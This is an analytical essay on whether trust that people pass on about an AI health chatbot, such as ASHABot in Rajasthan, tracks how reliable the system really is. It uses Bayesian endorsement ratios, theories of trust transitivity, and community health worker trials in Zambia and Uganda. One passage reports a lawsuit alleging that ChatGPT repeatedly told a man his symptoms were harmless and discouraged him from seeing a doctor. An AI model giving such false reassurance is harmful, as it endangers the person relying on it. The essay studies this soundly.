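# When trust passed through intermediaries tracks an AI system's actual trustworthiness

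## Trust in an AI system that comes through another person

Few of the people who act on an AI system's advice have tested the system themselves. Many take their view of it from somebody they already know, such as a doctor who uses it, a colleague who recommends it, or a local leader who warns against it. An intermediary is a person like this, or an organisation such as a health ministry, whose statements about the system or use of it affect how much others trust it. The listener is the person who forms trust from what the intermediary says or does, and an endorsement is anything the intermediary says or does that signals that people can rely on the system. The listener's trust may track how well the system works, or it may depend only on their relationship with the intermediary.

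Mani Devi, a village health worker in Rajasthan, in north-western India, saw a newborn who was not gaining weight and did not know how serious this was or what to advise. She typed a question in Hindi on WhatsApp to ASHABot, a chatbot for health workers, and learned that a baby of that age should weigh around 4 to 5 kilograms. This baby weighed less, so she asked what to do. The chatbot advised feeding the baby eight to ten times a day and explained how to counsel the mother without alarming her. Microsoft, whose researchers developed the underlying technology, published this account in *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers*. It ends before Mani Devi talks to the mother. Suppose she passed on the chatbot's advice. The mother would then have advice from a system she has never used, and she would know roughly only that Mani Devi thinks it worth asking.

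Some health workers do pass a chatbot's answers on to the people they care for. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) followed 20 health workers and 15 of their nurse supervisors in Rajasthan's Salumbar district for three and a half months. When an anaemic pregnant woman wanted to know what to eat, the worker visiting her asked the chatbot and immediately passed on its answer, which was lentils, rice, egg and fish. Another worker knew two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would leave them infertile. She explained the chatbot's answer, that irregular periods were a temporary side effect, and showed it to them on her phone. Both came for the injection the next morning. The researchers interviewed the workers and supervisors but not the women, so it is unclear whether the text on the screen or the worker's explanation persuaded them.

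### Health workers and opinion leaders

A community health worker (CHW) is a local person with short training who gives basic care and advice and links households to the health system. India's CHWs are the Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. There are more than 1.04 million of them, according to a government factsheet of September 2026 reported in IANS's *Over 10.40 lakh ASHAs, 10.58 lakh Anganwadi workers strengthening rural institutions* (2026). Each serves about 1,000 people. They get three to four weeks of initial training, and the government pays them by the task for work such as visiting pregnant women, monitoring newborns and advising on immunisation and family planning. AI tools are now reaching them for jobs beyond answering questions, such as tuberculosis screening and monitoring newborns, according to CNA's *As AI reaches rural India* (2026).

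An opinion leader is someone whose peers consider them credible and tend to follow their example. Unlike a community health worker (CHW), an opinion leader doesn't need an official post, so people in a village may largely ignore their health worker and listen to a shopkeeper instead.

The idea of the opinion leader comes from research on elections. *The People's Choice* (1944), by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, reported on repeated interviews with voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. Contrary to their expectations, they found that radio and newspapers changed few votes directly, and voters often said other people had influenced them. This suggested a two-step flow of communication, in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, who follow the media more closely, and from them to everyone else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld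 tested the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955), with interviews of some 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about household shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They found opinion leaders at every social level, but a woman who was a leader on one subject was little more likely to be a leader on another. Later researchers found the two-step model too simple, since much news reaches people directly and opinion leaders also take their views from one another.

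Mani Devi's case is similar, with a chatbot in place of the newspaper. But she may pass on both the feeding advice and a good opinion of the system that produced it. If the mother later asks a chatbot her own questions, she may trust it because of Mani Devi, who will not be there to notice a strange answer.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

More trust in ASHABot would be good only if ASHABot deserves it. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called wanting more trust "a stupid aim". The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. The sensible aim is to trust only the trustworthy, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill argued that if asked whether we trust schoolteachers, we should reply "To do what?" She might trust a particular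 teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

An AI system's trustworthiness is how reliably it does a given task in a given setting, whatever anyone believes about it. The chatbot ASHABot searches a collection of documents that doctors have curated, and the language model GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. Before the trial in Salumbar, field staff asked it 374 questions, and it replied 75 times that it did not know. Staff marked 273 of its answers accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete, and 9 inaccurate, so about 3 percent of the answers it gave were wrong. Two doctors who rated separate batches gave average accuracy scores of 94 and 85 percent, so the estimate depends a good deal on who is marking.

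How much trust is warranted also depends on the part of the system. When ASHABot has no answer, it forwards the question to nurses and returns their consensus, within hours according to Microsoft. In the 2024 trial, Ramjee and colleagues found that the nurses reached a consensus on 19 of the 264 questions forwarded to them, and that the answer took 59 hours on average. A worker could reasonably trust the chatbot's direct answers and expect very little from forwarded questions.

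Reliance, unlike trust, means acting on the system's advice, whatever one would say about it in an interview. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, pointed out that people tell pollsters they distrust hospital consultants and then complain when their operations are late. When people have alternatives, their actions are better evidence of trust than their statements, but actions prove little when there is no alternative. A mother who lives far from any doctor may follow the chatbot's advice simply because she can get no other.

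People can also use a system they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their human teachers but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking stupid, and who used AI constantly despite distrusting it. The sample is very small, but the Salumbar workers also liked being able to ask basic questions without being scolded, although they trusted the answers as well. An intermediary's use of a system is therefore not necessarily an endorsement of it. Mani Devi might consult the chatbot because she has found it accurate, or because it is available at night and never loses patience with her, and someone who only sees her using it can't tell which.

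Some philosophers would object to the phrase "trust in an AI system". Karen Jones argued in 1996 that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. On that view, the mother trusts Mani Devi but only relies on ASHABot. Researchers on automation use the word more loosely. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) defines trust as a judgement of dependability in situations of vulnerability, and a person can make that judgement about a machine. The looser sense is enough here because the mother needs to know whether the advice is dependable.

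### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. The usual reference for this idea is Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of how people come to depend on automated systems. It separates misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which people reject what it can do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces calibrated trust to a model Muir published in 1987 and to work by Lee and Moray in 1994, and credits Lee and See with the first full conceptual model.

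*When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, by Yarza Navarro-Schär, describes a lawsuit against OpenAI that is an example of over-trust if its allegations are true. A pastor in Florida says that ChatGPT repeatedly told him his symptoms were harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. People around him urged him to go to hospital, in effect warning him against relying on the chatbot, but he stayed at home. In July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

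One worker in Salumbar under-trusted an answer from ASHABot. She believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food, but the chatbot's answer was to take them in the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her supervisor, who agreed with her, and she kept to her old rule. The supervisor, who was the intermediary here, reduced her trust in an answer that Ramjee and colleagues judge to have been correct. Yet the worker was the heaviest user in the trial, with 555 of the 1,761 messages. Her under-trust of one answer is a reason to judge calibration task by task rather than by a person's general attitude.

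Lee and See's account allows for this. In Liao and Sundar's summary of it, appropriate trust has three aspects. Calibration is how closely trust matches the system's trustworthiness, resolution is how far trust changes when trustworthiness changes, and specificity is whether the person distinguishes between the system's functions. Another Salumbar worker showed specificity. She used ASHABot mostly by voice, but she had seen that it sometimes misheard spoken questions, so she asked her supervisor when she needed to know which vaccine to give.

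A person's trust can match an AI system's trustworthiness by luck. A mother who believes whatever Mani Devi recommends would trust ASHABot at the right level if it were good, but she would trust it just as much if it were bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust distinguishes trust based on good evidence from trust that happens to be placed in someone trustworthy, and this mother has only the second kind. For trust to track trustworthiness, there has to be a causal connection between them. O'Hara's chapter on trust online treats that connection, rather than raising trust, as the central problem. Liao and Sundar describe a test from Jacovi and colleagues, which is to change how trustworthy the system is and see whether people's trust changes too.

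The test for the mother is whether her trust would fall if the operators replaced ASHABot's language model with a worse one. She does not use the chatbot, so her trust would fall only if somebody noticed the decline and told her. Word of the decline would have to reach her through Mani Devi or someone else in her position.

### Two things to trust in an intermediary

The mother may have excellent reasons to trust Mani Devi. She may have seen her turn up for vaccinations, help neighbours through pregnancies and come back when a child was ill. This is evidence of Mani Devi's skill and goodwill in her own work, but hardly any of it bears on whether she can judge a chatbot. O'Neill's question, "To do what?", applies to her as it does to the schoolteacher. The Decatur women seem to have made a similar distinction when they took fashion advice from one neighbour and political opinions from another.

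An intermediary's goodwill and her estimate of an AI system are easy to confuse because both come in one sentence from one person. When Mani Devi tells a mother, "The chatbot says to feed him more often," she conveys her concern for the baby, which the mother can see, and her estimate of the chatbot, which the mother cannot check. O'Neill noted that when people cannot assess information for themselves and turn to an adviser, they have already placed trust in the adviser. Goodwill does little to make the estimate accurate, because a kind and conscientious worker who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will pass on both with equal sincerity.

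Workers in Salumbar began forming that estimate sensibly, by asking the chatbot questions they could already answer, and when unsure they checked with supervisors, doctors or handbooks. The answers held up and the workers gradually checked less. But asking questions they could already answer tested the chatbot where they least needed it. Part of their trust also came from the government's association with the chatbot. ASHABot's welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner, and one worker, who told the researchers that "whatever the government says is correct," was herself a listener with the government as her intermediary.

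The trial also gives a rough idea of how many errors the workers missed. ASHABot answered about 1,350 clinical questions directly. If 2 or 3 percent of the answers were wrong, as the earlier test by field staff suggests, about 25 to 40 wrong answers reached the workers. In interviews, they recalled two answers that clashed with what they believed, one on iron tablets and one on an ASHA's duties towards victims of violence. The chatbot was right both times. The error rate comes from a different set of questions, and interviews are a poor way to count errors, but nothing here suggests that the workers were filtering out the wrong answers. *We Are Tired of Explaining*, a 2026 study of ASHAs' communication, also cites findings from before the current chatbots that ASHAs often treated AI output as infallible.

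Whether the mother, or anyone in her place, has good reason to trust an intermediary's judgement of an AI system depends on several links between the system and the listener. The first is how the intermediary judges the system. Mani Devi will see within weeks whether the baby gains weight, which is some check on the feeding advice, but many answers have no visible result, so she has to recognise a bad one by its content. The value of her endorsement depends on how much more often she vouches for right answers than for wrong ones.

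The next link is what she gains by vouching for the chatbot. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa et al., 2025) notes that health workers value AI output partly because it lends legitimacy to their own advice. A worker who holds up her phone to win an argument has that motive whether or not the answer is right. The listener then decides how far to believe Mani Devi about the chatbot and whom else to ask. After that, the judgement spreads. One Salumbar worker played an answer aloud to 16 or 17 colleagues, each with about a thousand villagers of her own. Finally, if the answer turns out to be wrong or the operators change the system, the news has to travel back along the same path to people who may never have known where the advice came from.

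## How much an endorsement can tell the listener

When Mani Devi recommends a chatbot to a mother, how much the mother should change her mind about it depends on what else Mani Devi would have recommended. If she would have recommended a bad chatbot just as readily, her recommendation is no evidence that this one is good. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much the mother should change her mind.

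### Endorsing good systems and bad ones

Suppose a listener knows that 60 of 100 health chatbots are reliable. Before anyone recommends one to her, her probability that it is reliable, which statisticians call her prior, should be 0.6. A lenient health worker recommends 95 percent of the reliable chatbots and 90 percent of the unreliable ones, which makes 57 reliable and 36 unreliable. A recommended chatbot therefore has a 57 in 93 chance of being reliable, or about 0.61, so the listener learns almost nothing from the recommendation.

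A strict health worker recommends 90 percent of the reliable chatbots and 20 percent of the unreliable ones, which comes to 54 reliable and 8 unreliable. Her recommendation raises the probability that a chatbot is reliable to 54 in 62, or about 0.87. She misses more reliable chatbots than the lenient worker does, but her recommendation tells the listener more because she recommends fewer unreliable ones.

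The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Call the share of reliable systems that an intermediary endorses h, and the share of unreliable ones f. Then:

odds after the endorsement = odds before it × h/f

A prior of 0.6 is odds of 1.5. The lenient worker's ratio h/f is 0.95/0.90, about 1.06, which raises the odds only to 1.58. The strict worker's is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, which raises them to 6.75. The ratio measures the intermediary's selectivity, or how much more often she endorses what is right than what is wrong. If h and f are equal, the ratio is 1 and her endorsement should not change the listener's odds.

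A refusal to endorse is also evidence, and it multiplies the odds by (1 − h)/(1 − f). If the strict worker declines to recommend a chatbot, the probability that it is reliable falls from 0.6 to 0.16. If the lenient worker declines, it falls to 0.43, a much bigger change than her recommendation produces. She turns down only 7 chatbots in 100, but 4 of those 7 are bad. Her silence counts as evidence only if she has considered the chatbot.

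Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, used Bayes' rule in this way to test a real endorsement, the privacy seal that the certification body TRUSTe sold to websites. He checked popular sites against SiteAdvisor's automated tests for spam, unwanted software and similar harms. Of the 516,183 sites that passed, 874 had the seal, or 0.17 percent. Of the 13,198 that failed, 50 had it, or 0.38 percent. That makes h/f about 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. Of the sites with the seal, 94.6 percent passed, compared with 97.5 percent of those without it. A rival seal from BBBOnLine, which examined applicants more closely, had a ratio of about 2.4, but only three of its sites failed and the difference was not statistically significant.

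TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study's conclusion, replying that on average 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification. That figure doesn't refute the study, because the ratio depends on which applicants failed. A body that turned down 12 percent of good sites and 12 percent of bad ones would have a ratio of 1. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor did not test what the seal certified. TRUSTe's rules mostly covered privacy policies, and a site could send its members hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that users read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If so, they were treating an endorsement mainly of a site's privacy policy as an endorsement of its conduct in general.

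Edelman blamed much of the problem on lax checking by a body that depended on its members' fees. *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* (2008) argues that public networks of trust would probably stay vulnerable even if the certifying bodies were perfectly diligent. Part of the trouble is that dishonest sites have the most to gain from applying for a seal, so f can be high before the certifying body makes a decision.

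The formula includes neither the intermediary's honesty nor the listener's affection for her. Honesty matters only through its effect on h and f. Suppose the strict worker gives her real opinion half the time and otherwise recommends whatever her employer has asked her to. She then endorses 95 percent of reliable chatbots and 60 percent of unreliable ones, so her ratio drops from 4.5 to about 1.6, and the listener's confidence should rise only to 0.70 instead of 0.87. But the lenient worker's ratio is 1.06 even if she is perfectly honest, because honesty can only preserve the selectivity of a person's judgement. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Transitivity in Trust* criticises models that rate an adviser only for sincerity on the same grounds, since a completely sincere adviser may be unable to evaluate the matter in hand.

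Affection works the same way. A health worker who is fond of a family may check an answer twice before passing it on, which lowers f and makes her endorsement more informative. The family's fondness for her doesn't change f, though it may strongly affect how much they believe her.

### Verdicts that pass through several people

Often the listener hears the verdict at second or third hand. Suppose each person in a chain passes on a yes or no correctly with probability 0.8, and that their mistakes are independent. After one relay the report matches the original verdict with probability 0.80. After two, it matches if both people got it right (0.64) or if both got it wrong, so that the second mistake undid the first (0.04), which makes 0.68. Each relay shrinks the report's advantage over a coin toss by the same factor, 2p − 1, where p is the chance that one person relays it correctly. After k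 relays the chance that the last report is right is:

½(1 + (2p − 1)^k)

This assumes the original verdict is correct. If it came from the strict health worker, who also makes mistakes, the same arithmetic applies to her h and f, which move closer together. The table shows what a listener with a prior of 0.6 should think after hearing a yes.

| Relays after the strict worker | Chance the report matches her verdict | Probability the chatbot is reliable, after a yes |
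|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

After five relays, the endorsement gives the listener almost no reason to change what she thought before she heard it. It may still persuade her, because the last person in the chain can be someone she knows well who speaks with as much conviction as the health worker did.

In practice, people probably make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If they tend to drop warnings and caveats when they retell something but seldom turn praise into a warning, f rises towards h at each step, and the listener hears yes about nearly everything. Mistakes may also be correlated, because people copy one another. But someone in the chain may try the chatbot herself and add new evidence to what she passes on.

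### Whether trust is transitive

A relation is transitive if it carries over from one pair to the next. If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat, Ann is taller than Cat. Many computer models treat trust as roughly transitive, and *A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network* describes "fierce discussions" over whether they should. Researchers in network security and formal logic have tended to say they shouldn't, while others accept that trust is transitive to some degree.

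*Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) objects that if trust passed on automatically, one party could add to another's trust assumptions without her consent, and sometimes without her knowledge. A mother who trusts Mani Devi would begin to trust a new chatbot on the day Mani Devi did, even if the mother had never heard of it, and she couldn't keep track of the risks she was taking.

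Christianson (2013) argues in *Living in an Impossible World* that if Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Carol. In his example, Bob trusts Carol to service his car and recommends her garage to Alice, but Carol has been giving Bob exceptional service because she is attracted to him. Alice gets a worse deal than Bob did, even though he had good grounds for trusting Carol and was honest with Alice. In *The transitivity of trust*, on Overcoming Bias, Katja Grace suggests that people partly recognize this. They will tell a friend a secret, but the thought of that friend telling another friend makes them more uneasy than the two small risks combined would justify. She explains this by noting that the friend has seen only how the third person treats *him*. She offers this as an observation about ordinary life, without data.

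I think this objection still applies, in another form, when the chain ends in software. A chatbot has no romantic feelings for anyone, but its results can depend on the user.

A health worker who types a precise clinical question may get a better answer than a mother who describes a symptom aloud in her own words. The worker's experience is then evidence about how the chatbot handles precise, typed clinical questions.

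Christianson's formal argument treats trust as a rule for forming beliefs. Alice trusts Bob about something if she believes it whenever she believes he has said it. Suppose Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Alice hears Carol make a claim. Alice might reason that Bob would believe the claim if he heard it, that Bob is competent, and that she should therefore believe it too. But she wrongly assumes that Bob would interpret Carol's words as she does. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol asks Alice to tell Bob that his security key is a certain number. Alice takes the number to be the key, but Bob knows the message means that Carol has destroyed the key. A similar mistake could easily happen with a chatbot, without anyone intending to deceive. The Salumbar worker who knew that ASHABot misheard questions checked its spoken answers about vaccines with her supervisor. A villager who knew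 only that this worker trusted ASHABot might have believed an answer that the worker would have checked.

Falcone and Castelfranchi add a case in which the intermediary contributes to the result. John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting, and Mary hands the registration to Peter. Mary may be stepping in whenever Peter falls short, so John cannot conclude that Peter would do as well without her. Likewise, a mother who has had good advice from a health worker using a chatbot has seen how the two perform together. If she starts asking the chatbot herself, she loses any corrections the worker was making.

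Reliance, unlike trust, passes along a chain. In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, the philosopher Mark Alfano gives the example of an airline passenger who relies on the pilot, who relies on the ground crew. The passenger relies on the ground crew whether she knows it or not, but she may trust the pilot and distrust the crew. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes the same structure in programming, where one AI agent designs a program and another writes the code. A developer who approves the design without rereading it line by line still relies on the first agent through the second one's work. Similarly, the mother who follows Mani Devi's feeding advice relies on GPT-4 and on the doctors who chose ASHABot's documents, though she may have no opinion about any of them. Some of the dispute over whether trust is transitive comes from confusing trust with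 reliance.

### Trusting a person and trusting her recommendations

The case for transitivity is strongest when the listener trusts the intermediary as a judge of others. Jøsang and Bhuiyan, in *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, distinguish functional trust, which is trust in someone to do a job, from referral trust, which is trust in someone to recommend a person who can do it. When Alice asks Bob for a good mechanic, she has referral trust in Bob, and Bob has functional trust in the mechanic he recommends. Falcone and Castelfranchi show that a person can have functional trust in someone without referral trust. A patient may trust her doctor completely as a doctor and know that he trusts a certain mechanic, but if she also knows that garages regularly swindle him, she will take her car elsewhere.

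They then set out when trust may properly pass from one person to the next. The listener must trust the intermediary to do some task, believe that the intermediary trusts a third party to do the same task, and believe that the intermediary is as good at judging how well others do it as at doing it. The inference depends mostly on that last belief. In their example of organising conferences, the belief is plausible because an experienced organiser can usually recognise another. It is less secure when a health worker vouches for a chatbot, since she consults it mainly about things she does not know.

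Falcone and Castelfranchi also require that the third party be as willing to help the listener as to help the intermediary. A mechanic may do careful work for an old friend but not for that friend's acquaintance. Software can meet this condition more easily than people can, because a chatbot doesn't need a personal reason to answer a stranger. The remaining doubts are about its competence and how well it serves different users.

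*A Definition of Trust for Computing with Social Networks*, a draft of Golbeck's *Computing with Trust* (2006), accepts the distinction but argues for ignoring it in practice. Alice may trust Bob to recommend a plumber but not to recommend other people to ask about plumbers. The draft proposes a single trust score for both, partly because social networks rarely have their users make such fine distinctions. It also argues that if Alice trusts Bob to give her good information, she can expect him to take suitable steps to get it, such as asking a knowledgeable friend. This shows that Bob will try, but not that he can tell a knowledgeable friend from a confident one, which is what f measures.

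### Multiplying trust along a path

Once a model has a single trust score for each pair of people who know each other, it can calculate trust between strangers. The usual method is to multiply the scores along the chain that connects them, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) still gives this as the basic method. If Alice trusts Bob at 0.9 and Bob trusts a mechanic at 0.9, Alice trusts the mechanic at 0.81.

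*Trust transitivity in social networks* (Richters and Peixoto, 2010) applies this to large networks in which each person knows only a few others. The paths between strangers get longer as the network grows, so if every score is below 1, the average trust between two people picked at random falls to zero. It stays above zero only if a large enough share of the links carry absolute trust. The Salumbar worker who said that whatever the government says is correct had such a link. Links like hers let a verdict travel a long way undiminished, whether it is right or wrong.

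Multiplication makes a long chain end in complete distrust, but a listener who has learned nothing should go back to her prior, as she does in the table above. Jøsang and Bhuiyan avoid this problem by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Three links in a row, each with 0.9 belief and 0.1 uncertainty, give 0.729 belief, 0.271 uncertainty and no disbelief. They then share out the uncertainty according to a base rate, which works like a prior. With a base rate of 0.5, the listener's estimate is about 0.86, and it moves towards 0.5 as the chain gets longer.

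*Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) tested such methods on Epinions, a consumer review site whose members could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. The data included 131,829 members and 841,372 marks, 85 percent of which were trust. The researchers hid 3,250 marks, one at a time, and used 81 versions of their method to predict each from the rest. The best version was wrong 6.4 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for always guessing "trust". On a subset with equal numbers of trust and distrust marks, it was wrong 14.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

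So a member's trust was quite predictable from other people's, but it is less clear that trust had passed from one member to another. One version of the method ignored chains of trust and assumed only that two members who trust the same person will agree about others. It was wrong 15.9 percent of the time on the balanced subset, compared with 16.2 percent for a version that followed chains but had otherwise identical settings. People with similar tastes may simply have picked the same reviewers. The test also measured whom members trusted, not whose reviews were accurate. Edelman's study did compare an endorsement with a separate measure of quality, and sites with the best-known seal did worse on that measure than sites without it.

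### Tasks that differ and rates nobody knows

The h/f formula treats a system as either reliable or not, but a chatbot can be good at one task and poor at another. The endorsement "The chatbot is good" covers both ASHABot's direct answers and its far less dependable forwarding of questions to nurses. An intermediary therefore needs a separate h and f for each task, and a listener who hears only the general endorsement may apply it to a task the intermediary wasn't considering.

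A harder problem is that listeners seldom know h and f. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024) discusses this problem for forensic experts in court. A juror can defer to the expert's conclusion, but to weigh it herself she needs validation data, meaning results from cases where the truth was known. For a health worker, this would be a record of what she said both about chatbots that turned out well and about ones that turned out badly. Few villages have had enough chatbots for such a record to exist.

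Suppose the listener thinks a health worker is equally likely to be the strict one or the lenient one. Averaging their rates gives an h of 0.925 and an f of 0.55, so a recommendation should raise her estimate from 0.60 to about 0.72. It should also raise her probability that the worker is the lenient one from 0.5 to 0.6, because lenient people recommend more often.

Now suppose the listener once heard this worker advise against a different chatbot, for which her starting probability was also 0.6. The strict worker turns down 38 chatbots in 100 and the lenient one 7, so the probability that this worker is the strict one rises from 0.5 to 0.84. The worker's next recommendation then raises the listener's probability to about 0.82 instead of 0.72. But a worker who thinks poorly of a chatbot may just not mention it. Her neighbours then hear only her recommendations and have little evidence of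 whether she is strict or lenient.

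## Community health workers and the effect of visible results

A health worker who gives a child a medicine is endorsing it, so the rates h and f apply to her too: h is the share of children who need the medicine and get it from her, and f is the share who don't need it but get it anyway. She rarely knows her own f, because most of the children she treats needlessly recover, and their recovery doesn't show that the medicine was unnecessary. Researchers in Zambia and Uganda gave community health workers (CHWs) simple tests to help them decide which children to treat, and compared results with and without the tests. The workers had much the same standing in their villages either way.

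### Treating children in the village

Many countries train CHWs to treat malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea in children under five by following written rules, an approach called integrated community case management. Yeboah-Antwi, Pilingana and colleagues (2010), in *Community Case Management of Fever Due to Malaria and Pneumonia in Children*, tested a version of it around a mission hospital in southern Zambia. CHWs there already treated malaria, but they sent children with suspected pneumonia to a health centre, about 9 kilometres away on average. The researchers randomly divided 31 village health posts into two groups. Workers at the control posts kept referring these children, while workers at the other posts gave them the antibiotic amoxicillin on the spot.

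Among children with pneumonia that was not severe, 68 percent of those at the amoxicillin posts promptly got a full course, compared with 13 percent at the control posts. Treatment failed in 11 percent of children at the amoxicillin posts and 20 percent at the control posts. Failure meant that after five to seven days the child was still feverish or breathing fast, had needed more medicine or hospital care, or had died. The two groups of children may not be fully comparable, because parents who suspected pneumonia tended to bypass the control posts for those with amoxicillin.

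Other programmes provide similar evidence. Yeboah-Antwi and colleagues cite one in Nepal, where female volunteers treated pneumonia and deaths fell by almost half among under-fives. They also cite projects in Pakistan and India that reduced child deaths. In eastern Uganda, *Integrated community case management of malaria and pneumonia* found that more children got prompt and appropriate treatment when CHWs could treat both diseases. The medicine itself also helps somewhat. Pathak, Nisar and colleagues (2026), in *Oral amoxicillin for management of fast breathing or chest indrawing pneumonia*, pooled four trials in children with cough and fast breathing and found that treatment failed 16 percent less often with amoxicillin than without an antibiotic.

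### Counting breaths

The same programmes also give antibiotics to many children who don't need them. A CHW usually can't check a child's lungs for bacteria, so she counts breaths. If a child with a cough takes at least 50 breaths a minute, or at least 40 if the child is one or older, she diagnoses pneumonia and gives amoxicillin.

*Rational use of antibiotics by community health workers and caregivers* (Graham, Sinyangwe and colleagues, 2016) reports on 1,497 observed consultations by 90 community health workers in northern Zambia. Field researchers filmed the workers counting the breaths of children with suspected pneumonia, and experts later recounted from the 537 usable videos. 92 percent of the children got the treatment that matched the worker's own count. But by the experts' count, 35 percent of the 202 children who received antibiotics did not have fast breathing, so should not have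 received them.

That 35 percent is about 71 children. The workers gave antibiotics to only 16 children whose breathing they had counted as normal, so at least 55 of the 71 got antibiotics because a worker had miscounted. A supervisor who read only the workers' records would have thought they almost always prescribed correctly.

Even a perfect breath count would select many children who don't need antibiotics. Fever, malaria, crying and viral infections can all make a child breathe fast, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Rees, Mahajan and Bassat (2024), in *Is C-reactive protein sufficient to guide antimicrobial therapy*, cite a multi-country study in which as many as 60 percent of young children with these infections had a virus and no bacterial infection. They add that only a lung biopsy could give a definitive diagnosis, so doctors can't easily tell either. In one Ugandan trial,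 CHWs recorded fast breathing in 88 percent of the children who came with fever and cough, so the count barely distinguished these children from one another.

### A malaria test in Zambia

Yeboah-Antwi and colleagues also supplied a rapid malaria test to the posts where they provided amoxicillin. The test detects a protein from the parasite in a drop of blood, and workers learned to use it in half a day. Workers at the control posts had no test and treated every fever as malaria, as their rule required. Over a year the trial enrolled 3,125 children, 1,017 of them at the posts with the test.

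Of the feverish children whom workers tested, only 28 percent tested positive for malaria. Workers with the test gave antimalarial drugs to 27.5 percent of children with fever, compared with 99.1 percent at the control posts. They gave the drugs to three of the 704 children who tested negative. In the valley 45 percent of tests were positive, but on the plateau only 11 percent were, so a plateau worker who assumed every fever was malaria would have been wrong about nine times in ten.

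Children at the posts with the test got much less medicine but did no worse. Treatment failed in 9.3 percent of them, compared with 10.0 percent of children at the control posts. Control workers had no reason to suspect a problem, because about nine in ten of the children they treated for malaria got better. They classified 2,082 children as having malaria and gave them antimalarials, and treatment failed in 9.9 percent. Workers with the test decided that 745 children did not have malaria, and treatment failed in a similar share of those, 10.1 percent. This comparison is rough, because about 260 of the 745 had pneumonia and were due amoxicillin, which probably helped some of them.

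Needless malaria treatment could also delay the right treatment. When control workers referred children with suspected pneumonia to a health centre, 22 percent of the families did not go, mainly because the parents didn't think the illness was serious enough, particularly if the child had already received malaria medicine. They seem to have taken the medicine as a sign that the worker had dealt with the problem.

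Household surveys before and after the trial suggest that families did not notice which workers had become more accurate. The share of sick children whose families took them to a CHW rose from 47 to 79 percent in the areas with the malaria test and from 51 to 77 percent in the control areas. The trial was in effect a version of Jacovi and colleagues' test, and families' reliance rose almost equally whether or not the workers could tell malaria from other fevers. Both groups of workers had received a newer malaria drug, which may explain the rise. For children with fast breathing, reliance on CHWs rose from 51 to 77 percent where the workers had amoxicillin and hardly changed where they didn't. Families could see which medicines the workers offered, and apparently responded to that.

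The trial didn't isolate the effect of feedback, because workers got a new rule along with the malaria test. They were supposed to withhold antimalarials after a negative result, and they may have done so without changing their minds about fever. But health workers don't always follow test results. Yeboah-Antwi and colleagues note that staff in health facilities often give antimalarials to patients who have just tested negative.

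### A blood test in Uganda

A later trial, *Point-of-care C-reactive protein measurement by community health workers* (Ciccone, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared the same workers with and without a test. It included 65 workers in 15 villages in western Uganda, all of whom began by counting breaths. Each month, three more villages switched, in random order, to a test for C-reactive protein, which the body releases during inflammation, usually in larger amounts when the infection is bacterial. Workers using the test were to give amoxicillin if the level was at least 40 milligrams per litre, and to advise fluids and paracetamol if it was lower. Children with signs of severe illness got antibiotics and a referral whatever the result.

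The workers gave or prescribed antibiotics to 91.8 percent of 587 children before the switch and 70.8 percent of 633 after it. The difference was about 25 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for month and village type. The workers also followed the new rule much more closely than the old one.

| Rule in use | Antibiotic given when the rule called for it | Antibiotic given when the rule advised against it |
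|---|---|---|
| Breath count | 497 of 507 (98%) | 39 of 77 (51%) |
| C-reactive protein test | 444 of 444 (100%) | 3 of 188 (2%) |

If we take each rule as the standard for who needs an antibiotic, the workers' ratio h/f rose from about 1.9 to about 63. These figures measure only how closely the workers followed each rule. Neither rule reliably identifies bacterial infections, so the workers' selectivity between children who truly needed antibiotics and those who didn't must have improved by much less.

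Children did about as well after the switch as before it. Treatment failed in 3.9 percent before and 1.8 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and no child died during the week of follow-up. Ciccone and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out a rare harm from withholding antibiotics.

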